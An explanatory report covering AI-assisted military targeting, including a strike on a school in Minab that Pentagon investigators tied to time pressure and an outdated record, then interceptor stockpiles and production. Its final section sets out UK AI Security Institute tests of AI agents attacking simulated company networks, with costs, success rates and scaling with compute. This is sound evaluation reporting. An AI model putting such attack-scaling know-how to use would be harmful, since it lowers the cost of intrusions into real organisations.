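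The first day is also weaker evidence of speed than it seems, because staff had chosen those targets before the war, some from records that were years old. The count therefore partly reflects a stock of targets and weapons built up in advance. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but experts cited in RTÉ's *'Tech bros are going to war'* put it at roughly twice the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. If they are right, the older methods could support about 500 strikes a day when planners had time to prepare. The tenfold figure may still be right for choosing and processing new targets.

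### The DASH experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force directly compared people and machines at one step, planning, in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Officers and software tools produced detailed plans for the same kind of problem, such as how to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons.

Developers had only two weeks to build their tools for DASH 2, held that summer, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. Freedberg's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that the tools wrote plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but some of the plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. The general who presented the results expected that people would have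 to check such plans for the foreseeable future. The factor of 400 therefore applies only to drafting and excludes the time an expert needs to check the plans.

In DASH 3, held in September, seven teams of developers, six from companies and one from the Air Force, worked with American, Canadian and British officers. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account by Henley, reports that the tools produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were viable 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the human plans. Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, also valued the number of options the tools produced. A bomber may have several ways to approach a target, each with its own risks, and software can work out many of them so that a commander can keep more than one open.

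These results probably overstate the software's advantage. The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48% figure is for typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) also noted that Air Force training doesn't usually cover this kind of scenario. The simulation left out most weather, which had caused the one error the general described after DASH 2, and staff added closed airfields and delays by hand. One American officer who took part called some of the output "80% solutions", good enough to build on. Even so, the gap is large, and it is hard to attribute all of it to these limitations.

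How much those 18 minutes matter depends on the target and on how long the other steps take. Suppose a strike takes 19 minutes to plan, 30 to approve and three hours to fly. Cutting planning to one minute reduces the total from 229 minutes to 211, or by 8%. But if aircraft are already overhead and the target is a missile launcher about to drive away, saving 18 minutes may determine whether the strike happens. Fast planning is therefore much more useful against moving targets than against a list of buildings.

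### What limited the pace

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much of the work did not speed up. If target processing became ten times faster and the number of first-day strikes only doubled, about 44% of the work must have stayed as slow as before. If processing became fifty times faster, the share would be 49%. This is only an illustration, because it treats two very different wars as the same task and the forces were not the same size.

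The daily pace of a long campaign depends on its slowest step, since targets wait there however quickly they arrive. That step may be supplying aircraft or munitions. Ohlund's bomber may need refuelling, surveillance, cyber support and other aircraft to suppress air defences, and a tool that plans all this in a minute doesn't supply any of it. Unlike the software, each missile can be used only once. Ben Ari (2026) reported in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* that by August the war was draining American military stocks.

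Good targets may also have become scarcer. The White House count included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Many of these don't move, so planners can list them before a war, but each successful strike shortens the list. As the list shrinks, the military needs new information to find more targets or notice that old ones have moved. Software can speed up the search of satellite and drone images, but it can't find a launcher that doesn't appear in them.

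Politics also limits the pace of strikes. ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) and Xinhua report that when strikes resumed in July, American forces hit 80 targets one night and 90 the next. They had the same software as in February and had shown they could hit ten times as many. The smaller number presumably reflected how far Trump wanted to escalate.

The Pentagon has published no figures that would separate these causes or show how long lawyers spent on each target. Commanders can shorten or skip review, unlike other limits such as fuel. When processing speeds up and review does not, a queue forms. Commanders can then either wait or check less, and before the attack on Iran they checked less.

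### The school in Minab

On 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 182. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation described its findings to Bloomberg, and the Los Angeles Times printed Bloomberg's account.

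The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Satellite images indicate that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the site kept its military label. Staff loaded it into Maven with other potential targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day.

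The investigators found that time pressure made the old error harder to catch. In the last days of February the administration demanded an overwhelming first blow, which left less time to finalise targets. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some Centcom staff relied on it too much and expected it to flag outdated information, although the officials could not explain why staff expected this. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarised a harsher account from CNN's sources, who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to verify old information again, and that senior officers ignored them for "expediency".

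Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a function that rechecks the information behind each target and flags inconsistencies. According to a person familiar with the work, the function has caught some anomalies.

A review of the risk to civilians could have caught the error, though this is uncertain. After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, the Biden administration built up teams that map the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. If a first look at a site takes ten minutes, ten people dividing the work could look at 1,000 sites in about 17 hours, while one person would need 167 hours. No one on the team saw the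 Minab site, partly because commanders had left the group out of the planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory.

Speed was therefore only part of the cause. The record had been wrong for about nine years, and a slow staff using the same database could have made the same error. Maven's modest accuracy at recognising objects may not have mattered either, because the building's recorded location was correct but its use had changed. Verification takes time, though, and the push for a large first strike made time scarce. Faster tools made it possible to process the list without verifying it.

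The last step of the kill chain, checking the result, also broke down. Within a week of the strike, analysts had completed two stages of damage assessment that pointed to American responsibility. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) reported that by early July commanders had still not ordered the third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant information about a strike. Cohen's sources also said that Centcom had restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders still striking Iran avoid similar mistakes. An American official said that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage. Either way, lessons from the first day took months to reach people who were choosing new targets in minutes, if at all.

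United Nations investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime, and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Top Pentagon officials intended to hold back their own report until after the November elections at the earliest, but had not made a final decision, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. As of 22 November, the Pentagon had still not publicly explained the causes, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which cited The Atlantic. Most of what outsiders know about the investigation therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift the blame.

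### Time for judgement

Defenders of AI-assisted targeting argue that it gives people more time to think. If analysts really spent 97% of their day collecting data, a tool that collects it for them could multiply the time they have to check whether a target is what it seems. A Canadian officer who took part in DASH 3 also said that AI planning frees time for "the human aspects of warfare". Stanley argues that people and machines make different mistakes and can catch each other's. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, says that people will always make the final decision to shoot. Supporters also note that the software can keep records that would make it easier for a later audit to trace who approved what.

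Much of this convincingly describes what the tools allow. Palantir's new function, for example, can check every target on a list for signs that the site has changed, and repeat the check the night before the attack. A staff of 20 working by hand, at ten minutes a target, would need more than eight hours to go through 1,000 targets once. If such a check had covered the satellite images of Minab or the remarks from 2019, it might well have saved the school.

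However, commanders can use the saved time for more targets instead. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If a cell of 20 people, each working one 12-hour shift, had to review them all that day, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's attention. At 5,000 targets, it would get less than three. At that pace, a person can still make the decision but mostly has to trust what is on the screen. The real numbers for Iran are not public, and staff reviewed many of the first day's targets beforehand.

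Critics describe this as a rubber stamp. They worry about "cognitive offloading", in which people who leave the analysis to software for long enough lose the ability to catch its mistakes. People at Centcom expected Maven to notice stale information, which fits this worry quite well. Striking more targets adds to the risk even if people stay alert. If one target in a thousand is wrong, 100 strikes will probably include no error, while 13,000 will include about 13. A military that strikes more targets therefore needs a lower error rate to keep the number of mistakes constant.

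The defenders' case depends more on how the military uses the time it saves than on the software. Before the attack on Iran, the Pentagon cut the staff who checked for civilians and raised the number of targets. It could have kept the old pace and used Maven to check each target more thoroughly, or kept the new pace and hired more reviewers. Either choice would have given up some of the advantage that commanders wanted from speed.

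### Did faster strikes shorten the war?

Trump forecast at the start that the war would last four to five weeks (Al-Sharif, *Trump’s ‘no war, no peace’ strategy on Iran has run its course*). The main air campaign took about five and a half weeks, close to his forecast. But nine months after the first strikes, American ships were still blockading Iran and ships in the strait were still coming under attack.

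The best argument that speed helped concerns the first days of the war, when Pentagon planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. According to Hvylya, an anonymous source told The Washington Post that Maven and Claude had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations", which reduced Iran's ability to strike back. That may well be true, because a slower campaign would have given Iran more time to move its launchers, and the United States could have lost more aircraft and crews. But Iran still fired on American bases on the first day, so the attack didn't fully prevent a response.

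Faster targeting cannot resolve most of what remains in dispute. Iran wants the blockade lifted, and the United States wants Iran to end its nuclear programme. Iran's top security official said on 4 December that the strait would stay closed until Iran's seven conditions were met, with "no exceptions", as CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported. The next day Iran said that explosions had struck five tankers there, according to The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 282*.

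By then 280 days had passed since the first strikes, and the main air campaign had taken up 38 of them, or 14%. If American forces had hit all 13,000 targets in an instant and the rest of the war had taken as long as it did, the war so far would have been only 14% shorter. A sudden blow might also shorten the rest of the war by making the enemy give in. The first day's strikes came fairly close to testing this, since they killed the Supreme Leader and hit more than 1,000 targets. Eight days later Iran chose his son to succeed him, and it went on fighting.

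## How long missile interceptors last and how long they take to replace

A missile interceptor destroys another missile in flight. Each works only once, so an army can defend its bases and cities from missiles only while its stock lasts. The United States relied mainly on two types against Iran's ballistic missiles. The Patriot works at lower altitudes and can also hit aircraft and cruise missiles, while the Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) interceptor reaches higher and farther. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026), the United States and its partners fired at least 1,700 Patriots in the first five weeks of the 2026 war. The factory was building about 600 a year.

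A stock allows two conversions into time:

endurance = stock / rate of use

recovery time = lead time + shortfall / (production − continuing use)

The calculation is simple, but its result is uncertain because the size of the stockpile is secret, the rate of use can change tenfold in a week, and much of the production goes to other countries.

### How long the stock lasts

The think tank CSIS estimates that the United States had 2,330 Patriot interceptors before the war and 1,030 when the April ceasefire began, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon pushes defense companies to boost weapons production*. The stock fell by 1,300 in 39 days, or about 33 a day. At that rate, the pre-war stock would have lasted 70 days, and the remaining 1,030 interceptors would have lasted another 31 days.

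By late July CSIS put the stock at 759 to 827 interceptors. If Iran attacked as heavily as it had in the spring, the stock would last a little over three weeks. But a ceasefire had held for most of the time since April, and the stock had shrunk by only about two interceptors a day. At that rate it would last ten months or more.

The first days of the war were much more intense than average. Iran launched more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones in four days, but a week in, its missile launches had fallen by 90% and its drone launches by 83%, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*. Crews reportedly fired more Patriots in the first three days than Ukraine had received in four years, according to Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'*. Ukraine had received about 600. If American forces had kept firing 200 a day, they would have run out in less than two weeks.

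The attacker's stock runs down too. Iran reportedly had about 2,500 missiles at the start of March, enough for 20 days at the opening rate of fire. Launches then fell steeply, perhaps because American strikes were destroying launchers or because Iran was saving missiles for a longer war. In the first week, outside experts couldn't tell which. Iran was still firing at American bases in Jordan around the beginning of September, so it had either kept some missiles back or made more.

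In March Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, forecast that the United States would use half its interceptors in four to five weeks if it fired them as fast as in the Twelve-Day War of June 2025, Military Times reported. The forecast was about right. After five and a half weeks the United States had used 56% of its Patriot interceptors and 42% to 49% of its THAAD interceptors. Grieco added that several months at that rate could empty the stock. That didn't happen because the rate fell, and over the next sixteen weeks the United States used only about another tenth of its pre-war Patriots.

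The defence of a particular base can fail long before the national stock of interceptors runs out. A full THAAD battery has 48 interceptors, and the United States has eight batteries. In the Twelve-Day War, American crews fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors, roughly one battery's load every four days. Navy ships carry their own interceptors but have to return to port to reload. A THAAD battery also needs its radar, and Iran destroyed at least one of the 13 such radars that the United States had received.

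### Counting a secret stock

The Pentagon does not publish its missile stocks, so CSIS estimates them from budget documents. It counts the missiles delivered over the past 20 years, which is their usual shelf life, then subtracts 5% for training and testing and the number reportedly used in earlier conflicts.

This method probably explains why Military Times still reported a stock of 534 THAAD interceptors in March 2026, citing a CSIS count from December. If 534 was the number delivered, subtracting 5% and then the 150 fired in June 2025 leaves 357, close to the pre-war stock of about 360 that CSIS estimated in April, according to Responsible Statecraft. The estimate rose to about 400 in May and 452 in July, presumably because CSIS had newer budget documents and press reports.

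By the April figures, the United States might have used 290 of 360 THAAD interceptors (80%), but by the revised July figures it had used at most 220 of 452 (49%). CNN's sources also put the share at nearly 80%, so the July estimate may be too low. CSIS's estimate of the remaining stock rose slightly after the ceasefire, from 232–262 to 234–278. The Los Angeles Times attributed the rise to resupply, but CSIS had found no new deliveries since August 2023 and expected none before 2027, so it may only reflect a revised estimate.

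The Patriot figures are uncertain too. The New York Times' sources said in August that the United States had fired more than 1,500 and had fewer than 1,700 left, according to *У США осталось менее 1700 ракет-перехватчиков Patriot* (Мамров, 2026). By this account, the remaining stock could be twice CSIS's figure. CSIS leaves out up to 400 older Patriots, but that explains only part of the gap. However, a US official told ABC News that CSIS's figures roughly matched estimated use.

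The estimates agree more closely on the share of interceptors used. CSIS's newest update, from 10 November, put the share at two-thirds for Patriot and around half for THAAD, according to J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026). Military Times' *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors* (2026) says the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) compared reported use with all past purchases of four interceptor types and found that the United States had used between half and two-thirds of them since June 2025.

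### How long recovery takes

By CSIS's July figures, the United States was about 1,540 Patriots short of its pre-war stock. Before the war the factory produced about 620 a year, but roughly half went to allies. Orders from earlier years were also so small that American forces could expect even less than the other half. ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026) gives 183 a year, which is presumably the American share under those orders. The time to replace 1,540 Patriots, with no lead time and no further use, depends heavily on which figure counts as production:

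| Production available to US forces | Patriots a year | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All pre-war output | 620 | 2.5 years |
| Half of pre-war output | 310 | 5 years |
| Deliveries under earlier orders | 183 | 8.4 years |
| Half of the output planned for 2030 | 1,000 | 1.5 years |

A realistic estimate has to combine slow deliveries now with faster ones later. The first Patriots from the large order in the 2027 budget should arrive in May 2029, according to *Severity Of America's Depleted Advanced Weapons Stockpiles Detailed In New Report* (Altman, 2026). Until then, analysts expect about 20 a month, or 660 in total. If American forces then received 1,000 a year, they would get the remaining 880 in less than 11 months and return to the pre-war level in spring 2030. CSIS estimates that replacement will take at least three years, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. is running low on advanced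 defensive missiles*.

These recovery times assume that the firing stops. American forces fired roughly 75 to 95 Patriot interceptors a month between April and late July, assuming they received 20 new ones a month. The factory's entire output was only 52 a month. The stock cannot recover while use exceeds production.

For THAAD, the lead time matters more than the production rate. At 96 a year, the factory could replace the missing 174 to 218 interceptors in about two years, but CSIS expects at least four. Interceptors that the Pentagon bought in 2021 were not due until April 2027, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Recent orders were also small, with only 37 interceptors in the 2026 budget request, according to CSIS's *The United States Is Set to Buy More THAAD Interceptors*. The Army has requested 857 for 2027, but the first of those would arrive in mid-2029. The CBO expects that rebuilding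 the stocks of all four interceptor types would take at least five years, even with higher production.

### Why money doesn't buy time at once

CSIS estimates that a missile order takes about 52 months from budget proposal to last delivery. The manufacturer needs 36 months or more to deliver the first missile, up from about 24 in the past, and another 12 to deliver the rest. That leaves about four months for Congress to approve the money and the Pentagon to sign a contract. Extra production lines would shorten only the 12 months of deliveries.

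Much of the lead time is spent waiting for parts. Nearly every major American missile needs a solid rocket motor, and few companies make them. SpaceNews' *Missile production push runs into solid rocket motor bottleneck* describes a study that found problems with motors and propellant ingredients across the industry. The study's sponsors, Raytheon, Ursa Major and X-Bow, would all gain from larger orders, but the Pentagon's inspector general independently reported shortages of motors, explosives, propellants and skilled workers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Iran war has cost on average $246 million per day* (2026). The Patriot missile also needs a seeker, the sensor that guides it to its target. Lockheed Martin, which makes the missile, is placing a $14.7 billion order with Boeing to triple seeker production. This will increase missile output only if the supply of other parts also grows,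 and automating the factory would not remove the wait for motors.

The industry has little spare capacity because the government once asked it to shrink. In 1993 the Pentagon told defence companies to merge or find other business, and the number of main contractors fell from 51 to five. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* explains that the remaining companies organised for efficient peacetime production because spare capacity seemed wasteful. The armed services also tended to cut missile purchases when they needed money for ships and aircraft, which are visible and last 30 years.

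Short contracts made the problem worse. The Pentagon usually bought missiles one year at a time, so a company that built a new plant risked having no orders for it the next year. In summer 2026 the Pentagon therefore signed seven-year contracts with Lockheed, worth up to $58.6 billion for Patriots and $35.3 billion for THAAD interceptors. Lockheed plans to raise its annual capacity from about 600 Patriots to 2,000 by 2030, and from 96 THAAD interceptors to 400. Longer contracts should also shorten the wait for later orders, because suppliers can order parts and train workers in advance.

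In August Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg gave companies 21 days to submit plans for faster deliveries, higher production or both. "Years-long development cycles are not acceptable," he wrote in a memo that The Washington Post obtained. The Pentagon said it would use the memo in planning its 2028 budget. That budget year starts in October 2027, so on a 52-month cycle, all the missiles it funds would arrive by early 2032. Feinberg can probably speed up work already under way, and CSIS expects earlier investments to shorten the cycle. But Congress had not yet passed the defence spending bill, partly because members were angry about the war.

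### Cheaper interceptors

An Iranian Shahed drone costs about $35,000 and a Patriot interceptor about $4 million, so a defender who fires one Patriot at a Shahed spends about 114 times as much as the attacker. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the Pentagon should buy cheaper missile and drone defences to cover the years before Patriot and THAAD stocks recover. Several already exist, including guided rockets and small interceptor drones that crash into their targets. The obstacle is partly bureaucratic. Congress provided $7.7 billion for low-cost missiles and drones in 2025, and Horowitz found that more than 90% was still unspent 13 months later.

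The 114-to-1 ratio is a little misleading. CSIS found that American forces rarely fired Patriots at cheap drones, although the Gulf states may have done so early in the war. When American forces used an expensive weapon against drones, it was usually an air-to-air missile costing about $1 million. Cheap interceptors would therefore save money and protect bases from drones, but they would save few American Patriots.

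They also can't stop ballistic missiles, which are much faster. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, sees no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD against those missiles, because the Navy ships that could help are mostly too far away. Experts quoted by Novelly and Williams (2026), in *There’s no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles*, doubted that cheap weapons or new contracts would fix the shortage immediately. Meanwhile, the Army is buying an older Patriot model for the first time in 30 years.

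### Making the stock last

A defender can stretch its stock by firing fewer interceptors at each incoming missile. Suppose each interceptor hits 80% of the time, independently of the others. Firing two at each of 100 missiles uses 200 interceptors and lets four missiles through on average, while firing one at each uses 100 and lets 20 through. The stock lasts twice as long, but five times as many missiles get through.

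The number of interceptors fired per missile varies widely. According to Popular Information's *Iran War cost methodology*, defenders reportedly used 1.1 interceptors per Iranian missile in June 2025, but American crews fired 30 Patriots at 13 missiles aimed at an air base in Qatar. Against the Houthis in Yemen, American crews averaged two per missile. A stock of 800 Patriots could engage 400 missiles at two shots each, or about 730 at 1.1. CSIS expects American forces to move towards fewer shots per missile. A Ukrainian air force spokesman said in November that Ukrainian crews had already gone from two interceptors per ballistic missile to one because they did not have the "luxury" of firing two, according to The New York Times, as relayed by the Russian tabloid Komsomolskaya Pravda.

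Commanders also choose more carefully what to defend. For much of August, American forces did not use their best interceptors when Iran attacked oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, but they reportedly used Patriots again when Iran fired on the bases in Jordan.

Another response is to take missiles from somewhere else. In March the United States may have moved parts of its THAAD defences from South Korea to the Middle East. Each interceptor moved shortens the time that the region it left can keep defending itself. PBS News' *U.S. Patriot missile stocks in Europe 'beyond critical' due to Iran war* (2026) reported that officials had told the Associated Press the shortage of Patriot missiles in Europe was "beyond critical". The acting Navy secretary said in May that the United States had paused arms sales to Taiwan to make sure it had enough munitions for the war.

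The shortage has probably hurt Ukraine the most. It received an average of 12 Patriot missiles a month from the United States in 2026, while President Zelensky says it needs about 150, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine is running low on missiles for Patriot systems*. By October it had only a few left. The United States approved a sale of 500 more that month, but Zelensky warned that deliveries might not begin for several years. Pentagon paperwork was reportedly delaying about 60 others that allies had already paid for.

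### The window of vulnerability

*Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* (Park, 2026) describes a "window of vulnerability" that lasts until stocks return to pre-war levels and then reach the higher levels planners want. During that time, China might attack Taiwan or Russia might attack a NATO country, knowing that American bases could not hold off missiles for long. Tom Karako, who directs CSIS's Missile Defense Project, thinks the shortage itself could tempt an aggressor.

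The argument is strongest for Taiwan. China has thousands of missiles, and the Heritage Foundation's *Theater Missile Defense Inventory* concludes that the United States would probably run out of interceptors within days if China used even a fraction of them against American bases. An American defence official said that forces in Europe would "take punch after punch in the mouth" if Russia attacked.

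But this window opened before the war with Iran. In December 2025 General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, warned that stocks of Patriot and THAAD interceptors would stay dangerously low until 2030, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*. If the pre-war stock would have lasted six days against China, a third of it would last two days. That loss is serious if reinforcements or a ceasefire could come on day five, but matters less if the war would last months. Interceptors are also only part of the military balance. The fighting with Iran used almost none of the long-range anti-ship missiles that would matter most against an invasion fleet, although CSIS thinks those stocks would also shrink fast in a war with China.

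President Trump denies that there is a shortage. In July he said the United States had "far more than we need", though he later admitted that the supply of some types was "a little bit tighter". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also denied any shortage in March. But in July he told the Senate that without nearly $90 billion in emergency money "we face critical shortfalls", as The National's *Why the US needs to rebuild its missile interceptor arsenal* (2026) reported. The White House still says the military has more than enough for all of Trump's goals, but it has not challenged CSIS's figures.

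The denials are partly right. The United States has plenty of short-range bombs, and CSIS has consistently found that it has enough munitions to keep fighting Iran. In its November update, CSIS expressed "great concern" only about a war with China. Officials also have a good reason to say little about stocks, since an enemy who knew the exact number could work out how many missiles would exhaust them. But a general denial is hard to believe when the Army has asked for money to buy 2,798 Patriots in 2027, twelve times as many as the year before.

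## What more computing buys in an automated cyberattack

A new Patriot interceptor takes years to arrive, but almost anyone can rent more computing within minutes. An attacker who uses AI to break into a computer network might therefore get further or finish sooner by renting more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, has measured this effect most clearly. In its experiments, each doubling of the amount of computing added about the same amount of progress, while newer models got much further with the same amount of computing. By December 2026, the best model AISI had tested broke into a well-secured simulated company network on every attempt, typically in 15 hours and for $168.

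### Thirty-two steps

AISI runs these experiments on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks. The first, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with about 20 computers. An AI agent starts with access to the network but no passwords, and must complete a chain of 32 steps to take full control. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for this, and later estimated 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system and has seven steps. The designers of both networks planted security flaws for the agent to find.

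*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each attempt had a fixed budget of tokens, the pieces of text (often parts of words) that language models read and write. The budget is a measure of inference compute, the computing used to run a trained model rather than train it.

With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the operator. Progress rose with the logarithm of the budget, with no sign of a plateau. The best single attempt completed 22 steps, but those would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. On the industrial network, even the newest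 models averaged fewer than 1.5 of the seven steps.

Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10, and completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the company network in The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI later put the figure at 3 of 10.

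The table shows results on The Last Ones with 100 million tokens. The July results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are Chinese "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run.

| Model | Released | Average steps | Complete takeovers |
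|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best American models | By July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

### Ten times the budget

Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 15.6 with 100 million. If progress rises with the logarithm of the budget, then

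average steps = 9.8 + 5.8 × log10(tokens / 10 million)

Each tenfold increase in tokens adds 5.8 steps, and each doubling adds about 1.7. An attempt with 100 million tokens cost roughly $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* An attempt that got 5.8 steps further would therefore take a billion tokens and cost $850, and one that completed all 32 steps would take 67 billion tokens and cost about $57,000. The formula may well fail long before that, because a model can reach a step that it cannot complete with any number of tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

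An attacker with a hundred times as much money as another gets only 11.6 steps further into the same network. Those steps matter a great deal if the valuable data lie behind them. But the richer attacker can often do better by spending the smaller budget on each of a hundred companies, because the number of break-ins then rises in proportion to spending. Extra money therefore helps a criminal gang that will take any victim more than it helps a spy who has to get into one particular network.

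A rich attacker can also pay for repeated attempts, which help only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it succeeds 30% of the time, as the first version of Mythos Preview did, three independent attempts give a 66% chance of at least one success, and ten give 97%.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security firm Irregular, found that the average number of tokens used per success first fell and then rose as the budget per attempt grew. It rose because the extra tokens went into attempts that had already gone wrong. Older models gained less from a large budget, and many lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a failure. Newer models kept improving, and solved about another 8% of AISI's tasks when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The pattern may be specific to hacking, since some results on ordinary software tasks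 don't show it.

A newer model can achieve the same result with a smaller token budget. By the formula, Opus 4.6 would need about 13 times as many tokens to match the 22 steps that Mythos Preview averaged two months later. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, so it was cheaper overall. When two models are closer in ability, the older or cheaper one can be better value. The security firm XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often worked as well as using Mythos Preview, or better, and cost less, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

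An attacker with little money can wait for open-weight models to improve. AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview did, though less reliably. Defenders have the same few months to prepare. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. An attempt with 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far than the leading closed models.

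### A harder network

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed attempt, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Sol might have succeeded with a much larger budget, but because it never succeeded, there is no way to estimate how large.

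GPT-6 Astra's median attempt took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier networks.

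### Tokens and hours

A token budget is a better guide to an attempt's cost than to how long it takes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, or about 1,300 a second. A model writing 100 tokens a second without a pause would produce only 5.5 million in that time, so most of the tokens were probably text that the model read. Agents typically reread their history before each action. If each of 100 actions adds 2,000 tokens, the history grows to only 200,000 tokens, but the agent processes about 10 million. Computers can read many tokens at once but usually have to write them one after another, so two attempts with the same token count can take very different amounts of time.

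The time a human expert needs for a task doesn't predict how long a model will take. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds on a task for which AISI allows an expert about 12 hours. That is about 70 times faster. But the best Opus 4.6 attempt on The Last Ones took around ten hours to do what an expert could do in six.

Using ten times as many tokens on one long attempt takes roughly ten times as long. At Opus 4.6's speed, the 67 billion tokens in the earlier example would take nine months. But separate attempts can run at the same time.

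The Zero Energy results show roughly how much time parallel attempts can save. If an attacker had started all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts together, on identical networks, the first would have succeeded after 5 hours and 18 minutes instead of the typical 15.4 hours. Stopping the other 11 at that point would have kept the total cost to around $700, so the attacker would have paid about four times as much to finish about three times as fast. Adding more attempts would save less and less time, because even the fastest attempt has to take its steps in order. In a real company's network, 12 intruders would also be easier to notice than one.

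### The doubling time

AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving, using time horizons. A time horizon is usually the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a stricter success rate of 80%. Its task lengths come from timing experts on more than a third of the tasks and from expert estimates for the rest. Every model gets 2.5 million tokens per task, which makes results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. Under these rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

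In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model produced estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The research group METR's data on ordinary software tasks gave a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

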